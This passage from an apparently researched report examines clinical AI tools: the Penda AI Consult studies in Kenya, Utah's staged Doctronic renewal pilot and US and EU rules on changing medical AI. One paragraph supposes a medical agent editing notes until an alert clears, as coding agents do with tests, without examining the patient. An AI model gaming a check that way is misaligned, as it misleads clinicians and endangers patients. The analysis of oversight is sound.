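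The tool had little effect in the first month, when clinicians who saw the red alerts left them unresolved nearly as often as the shadow group, in 35% to 40% of visits. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the others, and told each clinician how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20%, while the shadow group stayed near 40%. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, which could have been due to chance, and 12.7% afterwards. This result reflects the alerts and the coaching together, so a clinic that installed only the software might see a much smaller reduction in errors.

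Some of this improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. Clinicians who know that someone is counting their red alerts can clear an alert by treating the patient better or by writing a fuller note. Notes did get longer, and the physicians on the panel saw only the notes. When OpenAI's own models did the rating, the drop in treatment errors looked larger, at 19% to 22%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people aim at it, because a language model also generated the alerts. The danger would be greater with an agent. Coding agents revise their work until the tests pass, and a medical agent could similarly revise a note until the alert turned green, without anyone examining the patient.

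OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, and all but one of the authors came from OpenAI or Penda. They did report the less flattering result, which came from Penda's phone calls to patients eight days after the visit. In the AI Consult group, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Only about 39% of patients answered, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

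### The randomized trial

A formal trial followed within days, and *Nature Medicine* published it in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants who didn't know the assignments called the patients on days 3 and 14. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned hospital care, missed diagnoses, wrong prescriptions and death. Two physicians who also didn't know the assignments judged each possible failure.

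Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it, but after statistical adjustment the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, so the result is consistent with no effect.

Agweyu and colleagues don't explain why the two results point in opposite directions, but their table of patients suggests a reason. The trial randomized officers, not patients, so each group's patients depended on where its officers worked. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the tool group and only 401 to the other. At the Pipeline clinic the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures were more common at the clinics where the tool group saw most of its patients, the raw totals would make the tool look worse than it was. Here is an invented example with two clinics:

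| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both together | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) |

The tool cuts failures by a fifth in each clinic, but the combined rate is higher with the tool because most of the patients in the tool group came from the clinic with more failures. The trial's adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and between officers, which makes the comparison fairer. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favored the tool, as expected if this explanation is right. But the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the average, so the 14 estimates aren't independent confirmations.

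The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it's easy to overstate. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a US public radio story, reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures and adds that it was not statistically significant. A reader could still conclude that fewer patients had treatment failures in the tool group than in the comparison group, when eight more did. In absolute terms, the adjusted result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

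The trial was also too small to establish whether a 23% reduction in failures is real. Its designers planned it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a 23% reduction with the same reliability would take about 45,000 patients, according to a rough calculation from the trial's own assumptions. Hospital admissions and deaths were even rarer, with 27 and six respectively in the whole trial, and Agweyu and colleagues say that detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. Reviewers attributed no serious harm to the tool, but a trial of this size could have missed a rare harm.

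### What improved

The notes improved again. Six Kenyan family physicians rated 2,000 of them, and with the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the note's completeness. Part of the improvement may come from the model's own writing, since the record system let clinicians copy its suggestions into the note.

Most of the advantage disappeared when the researchers looked at particular decisions instead of overall ratings. They found no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics for fever, in wrong prescriptions of malaria drugs, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure and malnutrition. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so the researchers could have missed a modest improvement. But spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run.

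The same physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases and somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. If partial compliance counts, they followed these alerts far more often than clinicians follow medication alerts. But the physicians considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4% of the 1,000 cases. Low specificity was apparently not the main problem here, since the alerts were mostly good and clinicians still did too little in response. The review did not measure the tool's miss rate, because it included only cases that the tool had flagged.

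### From the note to the patient

In both studies, AI Consult improved process measures, which track whether care was done properly, such as whether the diagnosis fits the test results. It has not been shown in either study to improve patient outcomes, meaning what happens to the patients.

In software, the check and the outcome are close together. The salon test checks the hour in the email, which is nearly what the customer cares about. Tests can still pass when the code is wrong, as Gao's cases showed, but there are few steps between the test and the outcome. In a clinic, an alert helps the patient only if the officer reads it and changes the plan, the patient takes the new treatment, and the treatment makes a difference to the illness. Often it makes none. Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the trial, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician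 decisions in real-world primary care trial* that much of primary care deals with conditions that clear up by themselves. The 2025 study fits this. The panel found treatment errors in about half the visits, yet only about 4% of the patients reached by telephone said they weren't feeling better.

Outcome measures that rely on what patients notice can also mislead. In the 2025 study, patients who had received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate medication (7.9% versus 12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judge a visit partly by whether they get the medicine they think they need.

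Defenders of the tool can reply that 14 days is too short. In the WEMU story, clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy with what looked like a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert, she says, she would have sent him home. If his cold had then cleared up within two weeks, a trial like this one would probably have counted the visit as a success, even though the defect was still undiscovered. One story can't show how often this happens, but it does show how the main result could miss a real benefit.

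The trial may also have understated the effect for other reasons. Officers from both groups worked in the same clinics and could pick up habits from each other. Recruitment began in the same network four days after the 2025 study period ended, so some officers in the comparison group may have recently spent weeks learning from AI Consult. Penda also already audits its care, which leaves less room for improvement than in a weaker clinic.

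These are good reasons not to call the tool useless, but the argument about late benefits is weaker because the tool didn't lead clinicians to find more high blood pressure, a slow disease in which early treatment helps. Officers with AI Consult newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults assessed, against 5.5% without it, and started treatment in 23 of 132 newly diagnosed patients, against 36 of 153. Both differences could be due to chance. If the tool prevents harm months later, it probably does so in other conditions, such as the boy's heart defect or the missed anemia. To find out, researchers would have to follow those patients for longer and record whether they received treatment, not just whether the clinician wrote the diagnosis in the note.

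## Staged release of an AI that renews prescriptions in Utah

AI Consult left every decision to the clinician, but an agent built by Doctronic makes one kind of decision itself: whether to renew a prescription. Doctronic is a New York company that offers a medical chatbot and video visits with doctors. Utah announced a pilot of the agent in January 2026, using a form of staged release adapted for medicine. The Utah Department of Commerce's press release, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), calls the pilot the first state-approved program in the country in which an AI system legally takes part in renewal decisions.

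### What the agent may renew, and how it decides

The rules come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the state and the company signed in October 2025. An attached list names 192 drugs, mostly for chronic conditions, such as lisinopril for high blood pressure and sertraline for depression. The agent may renew a listed drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. It may not start a new drug, change a dose, or renew a controlled substance (a drug, such as an opioid, that the law restricts because people misuse it). These limits work like a coding agent's permissions, because a program can check whether a drug is on the list without any information about the patient.

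A request then goes through these steps:

1. The patient opens an account and proves their identity through an outside verification service.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software matches the name and reads the drug and dose.
3. The agent looks the prescription up in Surescripts, a network that holds records of what pharmacies have dispensed. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.
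4. The agent interviews the patient about what the drug is for, whether it works, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
5. The agent compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends the renewal or escalates the case, meaning that it hands the decision to a doctor licensed in Utah.

The agent must escalate when a case falls outside the guidelines, when information conflicts, or when the patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI system, can also send it to a Doctronic doctor. This option is useful because the pharmacist has professional training and does not work for Doctronic.

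### From every renewal to one in ten

The agreement divides the release into three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Under the signed text, phase one covers the first 250 patients "processed through the system", whatever drugs they take. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, relaying a Politico story, and JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* instead describe 250 renewals in each class of drug. The drug list has nine classes, so that reading would have required doctors to review 2,250 renewals beforehand.

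Phase two relies on catching mistakes while someone can still undo them, as does Claude Code's exemption for file edits. A doctor who finds a bad renewal within the hour can probably still cancel it, but a week later the patient has already been taking the pills. The agreement sets no deadline for the doctor's review, though the state has since written that it must come soon after the prescription.

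The agreement also specifies what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including how often doctors agree with the agent, but it sets no passing scores. The Office therefore has to decide what is good enough after seeing the results. Software companies often do the same, but they can usually withdraw a bad version quickly.

### The first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results that the state published in May. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for reasons such as needing new lab work. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information in the other 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

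Multiplying these out gives shares of all requests:

| | Doctor saw no need for more | Doctor wanted more information or agreed with the escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent recommended renewal | 65.5% | 6.5% |
| Agent escalated | 8.7% | 19.3% |

The doctors judged that 25.8% of requests needed a doctor's attention, and the agent recommended renewal in about a quarter of those. The 91% agreement rate looks better mainly because most requests were easy. An agent that recommended renewal for every request, without asking anything, would have agreed with the doctors 74% of the time.

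The 6.5% is a rate of disagreement, not harm, so it isn't comparable to the 17% of dangerous actions that Claude Code's classifier missed. A doctor may want a recent blood test before renewing, for example, and the result may well be normal. A doctor also saw every one of these renewals before it could reach a pharmacy. At about three months, Doctronic had rated the disagreements on a published scale and put none above "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

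Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the renewals. They judged each one on the information the agent had gathered, so if the agent failed to ask about something important, the doctor might not have known about it either. Both points suggest the agreement rate is, if anything, too high.

Another reported figure, 97%, is the share of recommended renewals that at least one doctor approved. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains that when a doctor asked for more information, a colleague reviewed that request and usually thought the renewal was fine as it stood. Both doctors wanted more information in the remaining 3%, which is about 2% of all renewal requests. If only those count as mistakes, the agent missed about a tenth of the cases that needed a doctor, instead of a quarter.

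I would not put much weight on the 97%. The colleague reviewed only cases where a doctor had disagreed with the agent, so the extra review could only raise the agent's score. Even if all the doctors, including the colleague, approved 91% of renewals at random without reading them, this method would produce a figure above 99%.

All these percentages are also rough because the sample was small, according to Fierce Healthcare. If they came from 250 requests, the agent would have missed about 16 out of 64, and the 95% confidence interval for "a quarter" would be roughly 16% to 37%.

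### What 250 patients can establish

Suppose phase one ends with no serious harm among its 250 patients. If the true rate of serious harm is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%. By the usual 95% standard, this result therefore rules out only rates above about 1.2%, or 12 patients in 1,000. For all but very small groups, dividing three by the number of patients gives nearly the same upper limit.

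| Patients, none seriously harmed | Highest true rate still compatible with that |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The table includes a row for seven patients because the risk differs so much between drugs. An even spread of 250 patients over 192 drugs would give each drug 1.3 patients. Real requests will cluster around the common drugs, so some drugs will have dozens of patients and many will have none. The list has five drugs in the class that prevents blood clots, where a mistake can cause serious bleeding. An even spread would give that class about seven patients. Phase one still ends for all 192 drugs together, including any that no patient has yet requested. Counting patients separately for each class of drug would have avoided much of this problem.

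These calculations assume that somebody notices every harm. Doctronic must report complaints, and bad outcomes "of which Participant becomes aware", but the agreement doesn't require it to call each patient later, as the researchers in Kenya did. A patient who goes to the hospital with a bleeding ulcer may not think to tell the website that renewed the prescription. The phases also end after a set number of patients rather than a set time. If requests came quickly, 250 patients could pass through before the first had finished a 90-day supply, which is the same problem as releasing the salon fix in June.

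A more basic problem with phase one is that the agent worked with a doctor who could stop it. According to the state's status page, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but how the agent would do alone has to be inferred from the disagreements. The 6.5% therefore matters more than the absence of incidents.

In phase three, rare harms would be hard to detect. If the agent renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month and got one seriously wrong, a doctor who reviewed a random 5% would find such a case about once every 20 months. Sampling can show that the agent has become worse overall, but patients and pharmacists would have to catch most individual mistakes.

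The agent may also change between phases. Adam Oskowitz, a physician and co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more, given how many escalations were overly cautious. This would shrink the 8.7% in the table but would probably also move some of the 19.3% into the 6.5%. Results from patients who used the stricter version would then be weaker evidence for the looser one. In its data sheet, quoted by TechTarget, the state welcomes the caution for now and says "we aren't rushing" to reduce it.

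### The licensing board asks for a halt

The Utah Medical Licensing Board, a group of doctors and physician assistants that advises the state on medical licensing, learned of the pilot only after the agent was available to patients. In an April 20 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board recommended that the state suspend the program immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

The board argued that a renewal is a medical decision even when it looks like paperwork. The clinician has to consider whether the dose is still right, whether side effects or new drug interactions have appeared, and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without this assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians (ACP) made a similar point in a joint letter to the board's chair and objected to any renewal that an AI approves without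 a doctor reviewing it at the time.

Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, describes another risk, which a count of wrong renewals would not include. Doctors use an expiring prescription as a reason to see the patient and check for other problems. If an agent correctly renews a patient's blood pressure pills for two years, the patient may still miss the visit at which a doctor would have found diabetes. The agreement limits this risk by capping the number of renewals before the patient must see a clinician, in person or by video.

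The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that a licensed doctor was approving every renewal before it went out, that Doctronic reported monthly, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. They also said several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch.

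This is a good answer about phase one, but the board was mainly worried about a system that would eventually work without a doctor's approval. The officials could only respond that the agent must prove safe in each phase before the next begins. How reassuring that is depends on how much can be learned from 250 patients, and then 1,000 more.

Who judges the results also matters. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversees the program. The state has since formed a joint working group with the licensing board, according to Fierce Healthcare.

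### Deciding without the patient's record

Critics also objected that the agent doesn't need to see the patient's electronic health record (EHR). The state took up the question in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6, which is unusually frank about what is missing. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected. It does not reliably show:

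- laboratory results, such as kidney function;
- blood pressure and heart rate over time;
- new diagnoses the patient may not mention, such as bipolar disorder in someone taking an antidepressant;
- hospital notes showing that a doctor has stopped or changed the drug.

A hypothetical patient has taken chlorthalidone, a diuretic, for his blood pressure for two years. Last month, a blood test at his clinic showed low potassium, a known effect of the drug that can disturb the heart's rhythm, but the clinic has not reached him yet. He feels well and answers every question truthfully, and the agent recommends renewal. A Doctronic doctor reads the same answers and agrees, so the pilot's statistics count the renewal as a success even though the answers did not include the low potassium.

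A better model would not have helped, because the potassium result isn't in anything the agent can read. The model could only have escalated every patient whose latest results it lacked, which would send a large share of requests back to doctors. A coding agent seldom has this problem, because it can open a file to see what a function does and run the code if the file doesn't answer the question.

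The Office considered whether to require access to the record or a video visit, recommend one of them, or leave things as they were. It chose to recommend one. On the first or second visit, Doctronic must encourage the patient to let it retrieve the record or to accept a free video appointment, and must note the reason if the patient declines both. The Office argued that a requirement would shut out many of the people the pilot is meant to help. It cites an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

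The best argument for the pilot is that an agent that conducts a full interview every time might improve on current practice. Clinicians covering for a colleague often work through a queue of renewals without looking closely at each patient's results, and Utah lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's approval. But the Office concedes that national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals are limited, and the pilot has no comparison group. Anthropic's classifier and testers faced the same commands, so Anthropic could say that the classifier caught more. For renewals, nobody has reported giving ordinary clinics the same requests as Doctronic's agent.

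The Office also acknowledges that long-term treatment, the very thing the pilot covers, is where a patient's history matters most.

The memo's other two arguments are weaker. One relies on the doctor's review in phase one, but that review is temporary, and the doctor may see no more of the patient's record than the agent does. The other is that the drug list leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the memo calls kidney tests relevant, and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust by blood test.

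The same memo also proposes laboratory requirements for several drugs on the list. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, it would require current lab results on file, questions about bleeding before each refill, and a doctor's visit at about 90 days. For chlorthalidone, it would require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill, which might have caught the low potassium. It proposes removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and other drugs of that kind from the list.

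Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly raised concerns about these drugs. The clinical experts who reviewed the list before launch had already removed some others. A program can easily enforce a list of permitted drugs, but the protection depends on who writes the list, and in this case additional reviewers found further problems.

### Who answers for a wrong renewal

Utah law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. A 2024 statute lets the Office set such rules aside for a limited time so a company can test an AI product. Under the Office's agreement with Doctronic, the state's licensing division will not treat the agent's renewals as unlawful practice. The division also will not discipline a Doctronic clinician merely for being the named prescriber on renewals the agent handled, if the clinician had no direct contact with the patient.

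In the later phases, a prescription can therefore go out under the name of a clinician who has not looked at it and in most cases never will. The pharmacist and the patient still see the clinician's name. But sign-off protects patients partly because the clinician who signs can lose their license over a careless decision, and the agreement removes that risk for these renewals.

Patients can still sue, because the agreement leaves private claims intact. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that, according to Becker's Hospital Review, holds the agent to the same standard as a doctor. However, the Office found a clause in the company's terms of service stating that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and a cap on damages of $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Because Doctronic charged $4 for a renewal, the cap would nearly always have been $200. In May, the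 Office proposed that Doctronic delete the clause and lift the cap for renewals in the pilot.

The waiver covers only state rules, but federal regulators have signaled that they don't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### The pilot in late 2026

Perrone reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. It had not done so seven months into the pilot, when Fierce Healthcare found it still in phase one. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) also reported that a doctor must approve every renewal. A Hungarian news report is weak evidence about a program in Utah, but it fits the other accounts. The slow progress counts in favor of the design, since every renewal was still reviewed despite the company's expectations and the political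 interest in the pilot.

In March, Mello criticized the lack of a plan for an independent evaluation. The Office has since started an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare, but Origo's October account still relied on the figures from doctors in the program. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that by November the state had kept the pilot and dropped two drugs from its list. The agreement's twelve months ended in late October, so the pilot can continue past that date only under the single extension of up to a year that the agreement allows.

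Utah has also approved other medical pilots, with some changes that address the earlier complaints. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that outside evaluators will take part. Another company, August AI, will renew prescriptions for stable adults. Its agent also checks requests against Surescripts and screens patients for suicidal thoughts, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). August AI needs written approval from regulators before it reduces human review.

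Nolla Health's agent goes further than Doctronic's by writing new prescriptions, for acne. A doctor reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out, the next 400 patients' in weekly reviews after they go out, and then at least 10% each month. These stages are smaller than Doctronic's, but Nolla's list has only eight drugs, all creams, gels or similar skin treatments. The first stage therefore covers about twelve patients per drug, compared with little more than one for Doctronic. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Nolla also met with the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

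## Changing and monitoring medical AI under US and EU rules

Software teams often fix a fault within hours of finding it, then read the logs to look for others. The team behind the salon website can do both without permission, but a team whose agent treats patients may need a regulator's approval before making the fix, and privacy law limits who may read the logs.

### When clinical software counts as a medical device

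The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which by law can include software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress exempted several kinds of software, including some that advises clinicians. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, set out four conditions for that exemption. The software must meet all of them:

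1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as symptoms, a single test result or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional or gives that person recommendations.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

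The guidance in force is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces its text with many examples. A program that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug, can be exempt. A program that detects sepsis and sounds an alarm is a device, because a doctor in an emergency has no time to check the program's reasoning. Small differences in what a program predicts can matter. FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against one program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but it does intend to enforce them if the same program predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

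AI Consult, the tool from the Kenyan clinics, could reasonably claim the exemption in the United States, because it gives reasons and leaves the decision to the clinician. However, the FDA also recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and validated the software and what data they relied on. That is difficult for a company that builds a medical product on a general-purpose language model, because it may know little about the model's training data.

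An agent that renews prescriptions on its own is much harder to fit within these conditions, because no professional receives a recommendation and can review its basis. If the agent gives recommendations to the patient instead, FDA treats it as a device. A company could argue that renewals are administrative work, which has its own exemption, but Utah's licensing board rejected the idea that a renewal is just paperwork.

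Adding a doctor does not automatically solve the problem. The guidance warns about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, and a doctor who approves renewals without examining them is not reviewing them independently. Whether FDA would act against a particular product is a separate question, and Utah's agreement not to enforce its own conduct rules doesn't settle the product's status under federal law.

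A company can change exempt software in an afternoon because it doesn't have to make a submission to FDA. The software is exempt partly because a clinician is supposed to catch its mistakes. A company that removes the clinician will probably lose the freedom to make changes this way, at a time when no one else is checking each decision.

### Asking permission before the change is needed

A device maker generally must file a new submission with FDA before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. For many devices, this is a 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers.

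A company can usually still make a quick correction that only returns a device to the specification FDA cleared, because this generally needs no new 510(k) under FDA's guidance on software changes. For example, if the cleared agent should escalate at a score of 30 but a typing error set the threshold to 80, the team can correct the error. If 30 itself turns out to be too high, the specification is wrong, and changing it may require FDA's permission.

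A predetermined change control plan lets a company ask for that permission in advance. The guidance in force is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), an August 2025 reissue of a text that FDA published in December 2024. The plan has three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The company lists the specific changes it intends to make and how the device should perform afterwards.
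- **Modification protocol.** It explains how it will develop, test and release each change, including the results a change must achieve before release.
- **Impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the testing keeps the risks under control.

FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If the agency authorizes both, the company can make the listed changes without another submission, as long as it follows the protocol. In FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), officials explained that the plan is optional. A company can still submit each significant change separately.

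Setting the passing score beforehand makes it harder for a team to lower it after seeing the results. Utah's agreement with Doctronic sets no passing scores. FDA's plan also has more force than a software team's internal checklist. If a company departs from the plan, its device can become legally "adulterated and misbranded", and FDA can then seek a seizure or an injunction.

King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices* quotes FDA's 2024 draft for all types of devices, which asks that a plan include only a few specific changes that the company can verify. The plan therefore can't authorize product improvements in general. A team can plan for a new threshold much more easily than for a fault nobody has anticipated.

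### A new threshold after three near misses

Suppose a company has 510(k) clearance for an agent that handles 10,000 renewal requests a month. The agent gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100 and escalates any score of 30 or above to a doctor. This sends 1,200 requests a month to doctors, who have time for 1,800.

In one month, pharmacists stop three renewals that could have seriously harmed the patients. The renewals have scores of 22, 25 and 28. The team wants to lower the threshold to 20, which would have caught all three.

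This change would send the doctors 2,100 requests a month, 300 more than they can handle. After four months, 1,200 patients would be waiting, and some would have run out of pills. The doctors might also start to read each case less carefully. A software team might release the change the same day because escalating more cases seems more cautious.

Suppose the company has an authorized plan that lets it set the threshold from 15 to 35. The protocol requires a test on 5,000 past requests that physicians have already judged. The agent must escalate at least 95% of the requests that needed a doctor and no more than 18% of all requests. At a threshold of 20, it escalates 21% of all requests and fails. At 22, it escalates 17.5%, meets both requirements and still catches the three known cases. The team releases the change, records it and tells the clinics. The whole process might take two weeks.

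| Situation | What the company may do | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold had slipped from its cleared value | Restore the cleared value | Hours |
| The plan covers the new threshold, which passes the tests | Release it under the plan | Days or weeks |
| The plan covers the new threshold, but it fails or the team skips a test | Probably make a new submission | Months |
| No plan covers the threshold | Probably make a new submission | Months |

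The reason for the change could also matter. The FDA Group, a consulting firm, lists changes that address safety issues or recalls as poor candidates for a plan, along with new patient populations and changes that may need new clinical data. The company should therefore ask FDA whether its plan covers a threshold change prompted by near misses. FDA encourages companies to discuss such questions with its reviewers.

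Without a plan, the company can still switch the agent off while it waits. This is quick and the closest option to rollback, but it would send all 10,000 monthly requests to doctors who have time for 1,800. The company could also warn pharmacists and ask clinics to look out for similar cases. If it makes a correction to reduce a health risk, it would generally have to report the correction to FDA within ten working days.

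Slow approval can leave patients at risk. If three dangerous renewals occur every month and the new submission takes five months, fifteen will occur before the correction arrives, and pharmacists may not stop them all. But the required test also showed that the threshold of 20 was a bad correction before patients had to wait because of it.

When a company can foresee the kind of change it will make, a plan gives it most of the benefit of both approaches. Many faults in language-model agents need fixes that are harder to foresee than a new threshold. If an agent misunderstands how patients describe a missed dose, the natural fix is to add a sentence to its instructions, a change the plan may not list. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) notes that generative AI devices can also change through their underlying model, the information they retrieve,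 or the limits placed on their output. If another company supplies the model, the device maker may not control when it changes.

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices built on generative AI (FDA, 2026). Its discussion paper considers judging risk by a device's autonomy and the harm a wrong output could cause, and evaluating devices somewhat as physicians are trained and tested. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that shadow deployment, which resembles Penda's arrangement for its comparison group, is one possible form of evidence. It also reports that the FDA paper discusses how to weigh too much escalation against too little.

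The paper also asks whether FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. This would bring medical regulation closer to ordinary software practice. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the idea is only a proposal for discussion. FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

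### Oversight and modification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes its main duties on high-risk systems. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. This covers most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The Act separately lists some uses as high-risk, including emergency patient triage.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists medical devices among these products. The EU's medical device law already applies and has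 its own controls on significant changes.

Article 14 of the Act will require companies to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unusually;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
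- intervene or stop the system safely.

In the United States, automation bias is therefore one factor in whether software is regulated as a device, while in the EU the maker of a regulated system must account for it in the design.

Article 14 does not require a doctor to approve every decision, so an agent that renews prescriptions on its own might comply if qualified staff monitored it and could stop it. But the staff would also need a realistic chance to catch mistakes in time, and monthly sampling like that planned in Utah would seldom give them one. The Act sets no minimum share of errors overseers must catch.

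The Act's rule on changes resembles FDA's plan. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes the provider determined and documented in advance do not count as substantial.

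Under these rules, the hypothetical company could write its threshold range and tests into the original assessment. But if a hospital made a substantial modification itself, Article 25 could make it the legal provider, with the provider's duties. The hospital might therefore have good reason to leave a bad setting unchanged until the company acts, even if it knows its patients better than the company does.

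The dates may discourage some improvements too. Article 111 generally exempts high-risk systems that were already on the market when the duties began, unless their design later changes significantly. A company with an older product could therefore avoid the duties by leaving the design unchanged, even if a redesign would make the product safer.

### Who may read an agent's logs

Monitoring after release depends on logs, and a medical agent's logs contain what patients have told it. Suppose an engineer wants to search every conversation for the word "bleeding" to find cases that the agent should have escalated. A similar search of the salon website's logs would raise few questions, but in a US clinic covered by HIPAA, whether the search is allowed depends on who runs it and why.

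HIPAA's Privacy Rule lets a clinic use patient information without patients' permission for treatment, payment and its own operations, which include quality improvement. An outside company that works for the clinic can do only what its contract and the rule allow. For most purposes other than treatment, both must use only the minimum information necessary. Research usually requires patients' permission or a waiver from a review board.

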